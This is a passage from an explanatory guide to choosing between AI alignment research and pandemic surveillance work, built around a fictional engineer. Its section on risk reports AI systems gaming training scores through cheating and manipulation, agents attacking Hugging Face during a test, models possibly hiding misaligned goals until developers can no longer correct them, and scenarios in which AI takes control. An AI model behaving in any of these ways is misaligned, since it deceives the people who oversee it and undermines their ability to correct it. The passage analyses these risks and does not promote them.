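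4. AI developers will use good solutions (70%). He thought they probably would if safe AI cost only 10% more and the explanation was fairly simple. A student objected that software companies often promise good security and then don't provide it.
5. His own research was the useful kind (50%).

The second link concerns Mara's alternative job. Shlegeris put AI ahead of biological risks because many people are trying to build powerful AI, while very few clever people devote their lives to killing everyone with a virus. If Mara finds that unconvincing, she has found a crux that most of her friends probably haven't mentioned.

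The numbers are nearly seven years old, and Shlegeris expected to think within a year that many of his remarks were dumb. The case for the third link has changed a great deal since then, because researchers can now run experiments on capable models. But the list of links is still a good template, partly because he was open about where his own reasoning stopped. At the time, he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical research. When a student asked why he had trusted its leaders over Paul Christiano, he said that his skills suited MIRI better. Although he had thought harder than most about his reasons, he said he had also counted the people who were much smarter than him, and there were two at MIRI and only Christiano on the other side.

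Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that his own reasons were fairly different. He thought research could be useful even if it never solved the technical problem. It trains people who can look for solutions later, when they know more about what powerful AI is like. It also builds credibility, so that AI developers will listen to safety researchers when it matters, and it can show which systems are too risky to build. Only the first two links were cruxes for Shah. Shlegeris had also mentioned training people, but as one of his "lame" extra reasons.

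If Mara finds Shah's reasons more persuasive, she would instead want to know whether a post would train her well and whether anyone who builds AI reads the group's papers. She should also be a little suspicious of how convenient these reasons are, because a person who answers every objection to a project by naming another way it might help will never find a reason to stop.

### Why multiplying the links can mislead

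Multiplying Shlegeris's five numbers gives about 14%. He noted afterwards that this was somewhat lower than his real enthusiasm for his work. Such a product can be too low for several reasons.

The chain may leave out other routes to the same result. Shlegeris's last three links multiply to about 25%. If training people had an independent 50% chance of making the work worthwhile (an invented figure), the chance that at least one route succeeds would be about 62%. Multiplying that by the first two links gives a total of 35%, not 14%. The two routes may not be equally valuable, but leaving one out still distorts the answer.

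The product also depends on how finely someone divides the argument. Shlegeris said he didn't let himself go above 95% on anything, because of a bad mistake he had once made. If he applied this rule to an argument made of ten certain steps, he would get about 60%, and he could make almost any conclusion look doubtful by adding more steps.

Another mistake is to treat links as unrelated when they tend to be true together. If two links each have a 50% chance of being true but are always both true or both false, the chance of both being true is 50%, but multiplying gives 25%. Shlegeris avoided this by assuming at each link that the earlier ones held, which people who copy his method will often forget to do.

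Skipping steps leads to the opposite error. A long argument can feel solid because each step sounds reasonable, even though its conclusion depends on every step being right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were worried about AI gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting. The institute doesn't yet know whether people who trust these arguments forecast better or worse.

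Mara can't judge whether 14% is low or high until she knows how large the benefit would be. A 14% chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a small, guaranteed one. The chain is most useful for finding a weak link that she has the means to check.

### The same advice for different reasons

Even if all eight of Mara's friends wrote out their arguments, the arguments might share few steps. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, but they agreed much less about how the disaster might happen. Seven at least partly accepted the usual story, in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two rejected it.

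One of those two, Alex Turner, thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose gave a takeover about a 1% chance. She was more worried that AI would lock in extreme inequality, which she gave about a 5% chance. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that couldn't follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts rely on.

They were also divided about what to do. Eight of the 17 emphasised technical solutions. Seven wanted regulation, and two others said they weren't enthusiastic about it. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular kind of research, with six in favour and two against. Belrose wanted more open-source AI because it would spread power more widely, although she accepted that it would make misuse easier.

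The interviewer warns that the sample wasn't representative and that nobody from MIRI was available. An expert who didn't mention a view may still have held it. Some of the 17 experts have probably changed their minds since the interviews. The interviews are good evidence that people who shared a conclusion could have very different reasons for it, but they don't reliably show what the field thinks now.

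If Mara's friends have different reasons for their advice, they are less likely to have copied one another, so their agreement counts for somewhat more. But they may agree only on a general worry about AI, and Mara has to choose a particular job. If Ines fears a takeover and another friend fears inequality, evidence that a takeover is unlikely would weaken only Ines's advice. The other friend may not have a case for alignment research at all, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could easily make inequality worse.

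Mara can ask each friend to finish the sentence "I would stop recommending this if...". Some of them will find that they can't.

### Turning a doubt into a question

After these conversations, many of Mara's doubts are still vague. "Maybe the risk is exaggerated" could trouble her for years, because nothing she reads will quite settle it. To make this doubt checkable, she needs to decide in advance what she'll look at, what result would count, when she'll stop looking, and what she'll do in each case.

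Each question's deadline has to fall before Mara makes her decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about dangerous abilities is clear and important, but it may not have an answer until 2030, and she has to reply to a job offer long before that. She should also write down the threshold before she sees the result, because afterwards she'll be tempted to move it.

The table gives seven of her doubts in this form. The thresholds and deadlines are invented, and someone else would need different ones.

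| Doubt | What to find out | Deadline | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surveillance job may not wait | Will the employer hold the offer until she has finished a trial research project? | This week | Do the trial before answering | Decide whether the trial is worth losing the offer |
| Her friends may mean another job | Do at least five of the eight still choose research when she offers security and operations as alternatives? | This week | Keep comparing research with surveillance | Add the other jobs to the comparison |
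| They may all have the same source | Do the eight rely on at least four separate sources? | Two weeks | Recalculate the 66%, which will probably rise | Keep it at 66% or lower it |
| The risk may be exaggerated | After reading the best case on each side, is she still above 60%? | Two weeks | Alignment stays ahead | Surveillance goes ahead, unless a trial shows she is good at research |
| Retraining may take years | Do three of ten current adverts for empirical contributors accept engineers with no research experience? | Two weeks | Apply now | List what the adverts ask for and estimate how long it would take to learn |
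| The field may have enough people | Do two of three research leads say they can't fill posts at her level? | One month | Keep her estimate of what she would add | Lower it, and look at other AI safety work |
| She may be bad at research | Does a researcher who doesn't know her think the trial project is good enough for an interview? | End of the trial | Go into alignment | Take the surveillance job |

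A doubt she can't put in this form may still be reasonable. But if she can't think of any result that would change what she does, she can stop spending time on the doubt.

### Mara's choice in numbers

The 60% in the table comes from a simple model of Mara's choice, in which every number is invented. Let p be the probability that the importance claim is true, meaning that extra alignment work is highly valuable. On a common scale, a typical person in alignment research does 10 units of good if the claim is true and 1 if it's false, while a typical person in pandemic surveillance does 3 either way.

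The break-even probability is the value of p at which both jobs come out equal. For someone with typical fit in both, that happens when

10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 3

which gives p = 2/9, or 22%. Such a person should choose alignment even if they think the claim is probably false, because they would gain so much if it were true. This is roughly the argument that many of Mara's friends have in mind.

But Mara doesn't have typical fit in both. Because she is already an experienced engineer, her fit in surveillance is 1.5. In alignment it is either 0.4 or 1.0, and she considers them equally likely, so her expected fit is 0.7. With p at 0.66, the two jobs compare like this:

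alignment = 0.7 × (10 × 0.66 + 1 × 0.34) = 4.86

surveillance = 1.5 × 3 = 4.5

Alignment is ahead by only 0.36 units. Her break-even probability has risen from 22% to 60%, so she now needs to believe that the claim is more likely true than not. Her friends' advice could be bad even if they are right about AI.

Her expected fit of 0.7 averages two very different possibilities. If her fit is really 1.0, she breaks even at 39%, and alignment is clearly the better choice. If it's 0.4, she would do only 4 units of good in alignment even if the importance claim were certain, and surveillance would still win with 4.5. The importance claim then wouldn't affect her choice, and she could skip every argument about how dangerous AI is.

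### What each check is worth

The value of information is how much better Mara can expect her decision to turn out if she investigates a question before choosing. To calculate this, she works out the best choice after each possible result, averages the outcomes, and subtracts the 4.86 she would expect from choosing now. The value is zero if no possible result would change her choice.

She considers two checks, again with invented figures. One is two weeks of reading about AI risk, which is equally likely to move p to 0.56 or 0.76. The other is a trial research project that has an 80% chance of being right about her fit. If it goes well, her fit has an 80% chance of being 1.0 and a 20% chance of being 0.4, so her expected fit rises to 0.88. If it goes badly, her expected fit falls to 0.52.

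| Result | Alignment | Surveillance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading lowers p to 0.56 | 4.23 | 4.5 | Surveillance |
| Reading raises p to 0.76 | 5.49 | 4.5 | Alignment |
| Trial goes badly | 3.61 | 4.5 | Surveillance |
| Trial goes well | 6.11 | 4.5 | Alignment |

If she does the reading, she can expect the average of 4.5 and 5.49, which is 4.99. That is 0.14 units better than choosing now. If she does the trial, she can expect the average of 4.5 and 6.11, which is 5.30. That is 0.45 units better than choosing now, about three times the gain from the reading.

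Knowing for certain whether the importance claim was true would be worth 1.29 units to Mara, while certainty about her fit would be worth only 0.86. But two weeks of reading won't bring her close to certainty about the future of AI, while a trial could tell her quite a lot about her fit. She should therefore rank her questions by how likely a check she can carry out is to change her choice, because ranking them by how much they matter in principle would lead her to spend most of her time on questions she can't answer.

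The order of the checks matters too. Mara's break-even probability falls to about 0.46 after a good trial and rises to about 0.85 after a bad one. Reading that moves p to 0.56 or 0.76 would leave it between those two thresholds, so it wouldn't change her decision once she has done the trial. She can therefore try the work before settling the debate about AI, although she'd still need to read enough to choose a sensible project, and a more thorough investigation might move p further.

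### How far this depends on the invented numbers

The trial's advantage over reading depends on how informative each one is. If reading could move p by about 20 percentage points in either direction, rather than 10, it would be worth as much as the trial. Someone who has read almost nothing might well move that far. If the trial were right about her fit only 65% of the time, it would be worth no more than two weeks of reading that could move p by 10 points. A badly designed trial that was right only 60% of the time would be worth almost nothing.

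The figures also don't include the time each check takes. If the trial took more than about six and a half weeks, the reading would give her more value per week, though she might still prefer the trial if she had time for only one.

The trial is worth doing only because Mara discounted her friends' agreement. If she had taken their advice at face value and started from 98%, alignment would be ahead even after a bad trial, by 5.11 units to 4.5. The trial couldn't change her mind, so by this reasoning she shouldn't bother with it.

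The payoffs are the least certain part of the model. If a typical alignment researcher did 100 units of good when the claim was true, alignment would be the better choice at either level of fit, and neither check would be worth anything. If Mara already knew that her fit was 0.7, the trial would also be worthless, because she would learn nothing from it. The model also leaves out the time she would spend retraining, the chance that nobody hires her, and the possibility that her research does harm. These all count against alignment, and they could easily put surveillance ahead because alignment leads by only 0.36 units.

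The 0.45 depends on the numbers put in and isn't a fact about trial projects, so anyone else should use their own numbers before relying on it. A spreadsheet is enough for this, and it is useful mainly for seeing which numbers would have to change to change the decision.

The trial is worth 0.45 units only if Mara can still take the surveillance job when it's over. If the offer lapses and she has no comparable alternative, a bad result would come too late to help her. She should first ask the employer how long they can hold the offer.

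## Checking whether the problem is serious and how much time is left

While Mara waits to hear how long the employer can hold the offer, she can start her two weeks of reading. Her friends' advice has left her 66% confident that extra alignment work is highly valuable, which is only slightly above her break-even probability of 60%. In odds, 66% is about 1.9 to 1 and 60% is 1.5 to 1, so evidence only 1.3 times as likely if the claim is false as if it's true would take her below break-even.

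She can also ask of everything she reads how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who has been alarmed for ten years would probably write an alarming essay either way, so the essay should hardly change her view. Her view should change more when people report a result that is awkward for their own side, or change their minds and explain why.

She could start with *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an introduction short enough to read in an evening. Then, for each question, she should read a good author on each side, one straight after the other, and write down her probability before and after.

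### The argument for catastrophe

The argument that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe has five premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at almost everything and can act for long periods without supervision.
2. Training can give these systems goals that nobody intended.
3. Developers won't reliably notice and correct this before they depend on the systems.
4. Some of the systems would serve their goals better by taking control from people, and would be able to do it.
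5. Losing control would be extremely bad and hard to reverse.

Someone can accept all five and still doubt that more alignment research is valuable, for example because they think it's too late for a newcomer to help.

### The evidence on each premise

The first premise has gained the most support in the past year. In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. In the second, he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he said AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and do about 40% now. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also thinks AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous ten years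 had.

The systems still fail at most of the freelance jobs, though, and progress in mathematics may not carry over to messier work. Companies have also predicted faster progress than has occurred. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined that prediction sceptically. The date has almost arrived, and METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported in November that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's date was probably too early, though perhaps not by much.

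On the second premise, Christiano notes that companies train a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it to score higher. He argues that this produces systems that pursue high scores, and that some have learned to cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) give the full argument in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

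Christiano's main example is an incident this year in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while cheating to get a good score. He thinks it followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, but adds that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. A sceptic can reply that these two missing features matter most. The researchers who compared studies of scheming with ape-language research would also warn against reading intention into behaviour that only looks intentional. The incident is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody wanted, but it doesn't show that such goals would extend to controlling anything beyond a test.

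Whether developers would notice is harder to settle, because in the worrying case they would see nothing wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project publishes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable system that understood its situation could realise that its goals differed from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. Developers learn from failures they can see, and they would see this one too late. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he doesn't expect people to solve it in time.

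A review by METR (2026) gives some evidence of how carefully companies argue that their systems are safe. In May, METR examined what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of its size, questions and framing.

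Reed (2026) interviewed the founder of Resolution, a new nonprofit trying several neglected approaches to alignment. The founder thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could work, but he says nobody has a strong argument that they will. This is much weaker than saying they will fail, and Mara should notice when an author treats the two claims as the same.

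The fourth premise has the weakest direct support so far. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR concluded that AI agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised projects. But the agents were "comically bad" at key steps, as Wiblin (2026) puts it in *Landmark new METR report*, and couldn't do meaningful damage. Christiano himself described the harms from this year's incidents as "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. His argument is about what happens when much more capable systems behave the same way.

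METR tested those models in February and March, and companies have since trained better ones. Mara should look for the results of the next round of tests. If newer agents are still bad at the same steps, she has a reason to doubt the fourth premise, at least for the next year or two.

### What experts believe

Christiano's risk estimates are easy to mix up because they cover different periods and conditions. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these personal judgements. In the November lectures he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and that any figure would be someone's subjective opinion. He also said the risk would be like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, which he doesn't expect.

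Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano the same month, reports another figure. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, without any slowdown, Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is a forecast of what AI could do, and an AI that could overthrow a government might not try. A friend who tells Mara that "Paul Christiano says it's fifty-fifty" has left out the condition.

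His opinion deserves attention partly because it has changed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longtime believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In 2023, in Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave very powerful AI only a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2040. When someone who was calmer than his colleagues becomes alarmed, he has probably seen something that changed his mind.

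But Mara shouldn't count Christiano and METR as two separate sources. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which he founded and still runs. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. Infobae cites Gizmodo's point that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo said it would be cynical to consider only that.

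The largest survey of AI researchers is older and much less alarming. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more or less likely than others to respond.

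Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and this survey suggests they aren't. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but they didn't expect even odds of every occupation being fully automated until 2116, though the two sound nearly the same. Opinions that depend so heavily on wording are loosely held. The survey still shows that a 5% chance of disaster was an ordinary opinion in the field three years ago.

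The best-known sceptics mostly challenge the first premise. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots and agents) "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September 2026. The same month, Expansión reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, amounted to AGI.

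Both could be right without making alignment work less valuable. If language models stall and another method takes over in 2040, researchers have longer to prepare, which helps anyone who still needs to train. LeCun's view would count against retraining now if it also meant that research on today's models won't apply to whatever replaces them. Mara should look for what he says about that, because a list of chatbots' mistakes won't help her much, and parts of it will be out of date within months.

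Reading more opinions probably won't resolve the disagreement between the two camps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, eight weeks of discussion did little to narrow it.

### How much time is left

Forecasts of when AI might become this powerful run from about two years to more than twenty, partly because people are forecasting different things.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. He pointed out that deep learning had taken no more than a couple of years to get past each barrier people named. That same month, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032, based on about 1,900 people. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% and considers the heads of the leading AI companies too optimistic. One of them,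 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 and "only a few years out" in June 2026.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute surveyed the experts in April and May and used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it had. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

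All of these forecasts came before METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up AI research. If it is, each model could help its developers build the next one sooner, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast.

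METR's staff spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The blogger thezvi quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that an index combining many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

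Mara should read the limits as carefully as the findings. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, METR also warned that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the project.

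The best public criticism comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that one recent model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord thinks that if Mythos was such a jump, the underlying speed-up is only about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may well be right, but readers can't see the other evidence and would have to trust METR about it. Mara would be deferring again, though this time to people who had at least looked at the data.

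In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A company preparing to sell shares might not mind a report that its technology is improving quickly. But METR takes no payment for this work. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it also found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

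Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures of progress. Three roughly doubled or tripled their pace around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration. In a survey of 349 technical workers, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, but METR gives reasons to doubt figures that high.

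Revenue is another check, since it doesn't depend on benchmarks. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing much faster than OpenAI. As its share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises too, even if neither company speeds up.

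The most useful evidence for Mara may be who changed their mind. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After the report, he said he had been seriously wrong and that it had moved him much closer to expecting superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build it within a year. They are colleagues reacting to the same report, so Mara should treat this as one update by well-informed people rather than two.

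She can also write down now how she will change her dates when Anthropic publishes its own analysis of the speed-up, which McCandlish said would happen within weeks. If the company's figure is close to Ord's 1.4, she should move her dates later. If it is 2 or more, with evidence that outsiders can check, she should move them earlier.

### What the dates mean for training

A strong engineer might need six months to become useful as an empirical contributor, while a PhD followed by a first research job could take six years. Mara can estimate how likely each forecast event is to be still ahead when she finishes. Suppose that the event has the same chance of happening in every year that it hasn't yet happened. If the median date is m years away and training takes t years, the chance that it is still ahead is

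2^(−t/m)

The table applies this from the end of November 2026.

| Forecast | Years to the median date | Still ahead after six months | Still ahead after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: full automation of AI research | 2.1 | 85% | 14% |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | 5.9 | 94% | 49% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts: AGI | 23.6 | 99% | 84% |

Assuming a constant chance is crude, and the institute's figures should be slightly higher because its median leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. But the pattern doesn't depend on the details. The six-month path makes sense on all three forecasts. The six-year path has close to an even chance of finishing in time on the Metaculus date, and would probably finish too late on Kokotajlo's.

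So Mara doesn't need to decide which forecast is right unless she is considering a PhD. If she takes the short path and AGI turns out to be decades away, she can still do a doctorate later, knowing whether she likes the work, whereas she can't get the time back if she starts with the doctorate and Kokotajlo is right. This argument for the short path is weaker for theoretical research, where most junior jobs are in universities. A doctoral student also does research along the way, so the six years wouldn't all be preparation.

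Alignment researchers might still be needed after AGI arrives, and some of their most valuable work could come just before or after that point. They might also stop being needed before these dates if AI takes over the research. If the dates are as early as Kokotajlo's, though, every month of training matters, and the surveillance job has an advantage because she could start it straight away.

### Whether preserving humanity is good

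The fifth premise is partly moral. Many people who recommend alignment research care a great deal about future generations. If everyone dies, all the people who might have lived later will never exist, and there could be vastly more of them than people alive now.

Mara doesn't have to accept this to take the risk seriously. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover or shortly afterwards. To use invented numbers, a 1% chance of AI killing half of the eight billion people alive today would mean 40 million expected deaths, not counting future people.

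The weight Mara gives to future people matters more when she compares AI with pandemics. A pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, who could rebuild. Someone who gives future people full weight may think that killing the last 1% would be far worse than killing the first 99%, and so put AI well ahead if they think an AI takeover is more likely than a pandemic to leave no survivors. If only people alive today count, killing 99% of humanity is almost as bad as killing everyone, and the comparison depends on how likely each disaster is and how much Mara could do about it. She can ask her friends which view of future people they have in mind.

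*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an essay by someone who had worked exclusively on AI safety for two years, challenges the assumption that saving humanity is good. Its first argument is that nobody can predict the distant effects of trying to steer the future. A surviving humanity might carry factory farming to other planets, or create huge numbers of simulated minds that suffer. As a nearer-term example, the essay says that Open Philanthropy may have increased the risk it wanted to reduce when it gave OpenAI millions of dollars early on.

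The second argument is about moral uncertainty. Negative utilitarians think that reducing suffering is all that matters, so they may see a vast future as a great danger. The essay estimates that people slaughter about 100 billion animals every year, most of them from factory farms. Even a 10% chance that humanity keeps treating animals this way as it spreads through space could mean enough harm to leave the value of survival in doubt. The essay recommends spreading effort across several moral views, for example by donating or by helping other people choose between causes.

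The first commenter found a gap in this. The essay moves between the view that AI safety work is slightly more likely to do good than harm and the view that nobody has any idea which it does. If nobody has any idea, there's no reason to support that work or its opposite, and spreading effort around doesn't help. The writer admitted to being closer to the second view and suggested favouring causes whose effects are easier to follow, such as caring for family or local animals, but then conceded that even helping a child who had fallen off a skateboard might have terrible consequences decades later. The commenter didn't claim to know that AI safety work is good either, and wanted evidence that would hold up against considerations nobody has thought of yet.

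The objection also weakens the case for both of Mara's options, because if humanity's survival isn't clearly good, then preventing the worst pandemics isn't clearly good either. It favors surveillance only to the extent that the job also prevents ordinary outbreaks, whose harm to people alive now is much easier to see. Alignment research also affects what kind of future people get, not just whether they survive. Someone who fears enormous suffering therefore has reason to care whether powerful AI does what people intend, though the essay's writer worries about what some people intend for animals.

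Mara can reasonably spend only a day on this objection. Philosophers won't settle it before her offer expires, and if she gives some weight to people alive today, she still has a reason to do either job.

### A two-week reading plan

The table lists the reading in order. Someone with one week could read what's in the first two rows, and someone with three weeks could add the public version of METR's report and spend more time on the critics.

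| Question | Read for | Read against | Move down if | Move up if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does training produce unintended goals? (3 days) | Christiano and Wiblin, first lecture | The researchers who compare scheming studies with ape-language research | The worst cases disappear under better test conditions | Different groups find the same behaviour without prompting it |
| Would developers notice and fix it? (3 days) | Kokotajlo's interview with Rodriguez and Cox | The more hopeful parts of Reed | A company publishes a safety argument that outside critics accept | Developers keep finding serious failures only after using a model |
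| Is AI speeding up AI research? (3 days) | Rodriguez | Ord's criticism, and the measure in Epoch AI that showed no acceleration | The time left looks too short for her to contribute | There is time to contribute, but not enough to wait |
| Could progress stall? (2 days) | Christiano's second lecture | LeCun and Marcus | Research on today's models wouldn't apply to their successors | The sceptics' own tests keep falling |
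| Is saving humanity good? (1 day) | The comments on *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* | The essay itself | She thinks a long future is as likely to be bad as good | She finds that people alive today are reason enough |

In the third row, more alarming news can lower her estimate of the value of extra alignment work, because there may be too little time left to do it.

### What it would take to fall below 60%

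To fall below 60%, Mara would have to doubt something that the value of the work depends on. Thinking that catastrophe is unlikely wouldn't be enough. Even at the AI Impacts median of 5%, extra work could still be highly valuable, because a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction is a far greater risk than most other jobs address.

She might conclude that cheating models are an ordinary defect, which companies have their own reasons to fix because customers don't want software that lies to them. She would also have to believe that the fixes will keep working once models can hide what they do, which Kokotajlo disputes. Or she might agree with LeCun that today's methods are a dead end, and add that what researchers learn from them won't carry over to later methods.

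She could also fall below 60% by becoming more frightened. If she came to think companies will probably build superintelligence within a year or so, and that nobody who starts training now can affect how it goes, she should put a low value on retraining. She might still want to work on AI, but in a job she could do immediately.

Even a weak doubt could matter. If she had been 90% sure there was still time for new researchers to help, and her reading cut that to 80% without changing anything else, her 66% would fall to about 59%. A change that small could easily come from which author she read last. If she finishes the two weeks within a few points of 60%, she should treat the question as open and put her remaining time into the trial project.

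## Checking whether one more researcher would help or do harm

Suppose Mara finishes her reading and still thinks extra alignment work is probably valuable. She could add little to the field herself, so she now needs to estimate her **marginal value**, which is what one more person adds to a field given everyone already in it.

With her invented numbers, alignment comes out only slightly ahead of pandemic surveillance. The two would be equal if she added 8% less to alignment than she assumed. After a good trial project, her estimate of what she would add could fall by about a quarter before alignment lost its lead.

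### Why an important problem may not need another person

Later arrivals add less because the best opportunities go first, and a simple model gives an idea of how much less. It assumes that the total value of a field grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so every doubling adds the same amount. If n is the number of people and k is a constant that reflects how much the problem matters, then

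total value = k × ln(n)

and one more person adds about k/n. When a field grows from 300 people to 600, the next recruit adds half as much as before.

Nobody has shown that alignment research follows this curve. Early researchers may have built tools that make newcomers more productive, and new AI models can fail in ways that nobody has studied yet. Still, a problem can be important without offering useful work to everyone who wants to help.

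A shortage of supervision, money or computing power can reduce a newcomer's value faster than crowding does. Suppose a research lead can spare ten hours a week to supervise five junior researchers, so each gets two hours. Adding a sixth cuts that to an hour and forty minutes. If people who get less than two hours start drifting into useless projects, the team may produce less than before. A group with a fixed grant can hire Mara only by not hiring someone else. If it has too few chips, or can't get access to the strongest models, she might spend much of her week waiting to run experiments.

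When a friend says that the field is short of people, Mara should ask what kind of people it needs. A group without enough managers needs someone who can run a team, and another junior researcher would make the shortage worse.

### How many people and how much money there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, compared with the same author's estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. The author started from a spreadsheet of known organisations and acknowledged missing some after a reader listed them. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page that repeats the figures, says they cover organisations that explicitly brand themselves as "AI safety", so they probably miss many people who do similar work at universities and large companies. This may be why 80,000 Hours' guess for alignment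 and control, around 1,000 people, is higher than 600.

If technical safety did double in three years, the logarithmic model implies that a newcomer in 2025 added half as much as one in 2022. Differences between specialities could matter more. Tom Milton, who runs the hardware lab Amodo Design, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on compute verification, checking what a data centre is using its AI chips for. If that speciality mattered as much as all technical safety research, one more engineer there would add 12 times as much as one more researcher among 600. It probably matters less, and governments may never sign the kind of agreement these tools would verify. Still, Mara would learn more from counting the people in the job she would do than from the size of the whole field.

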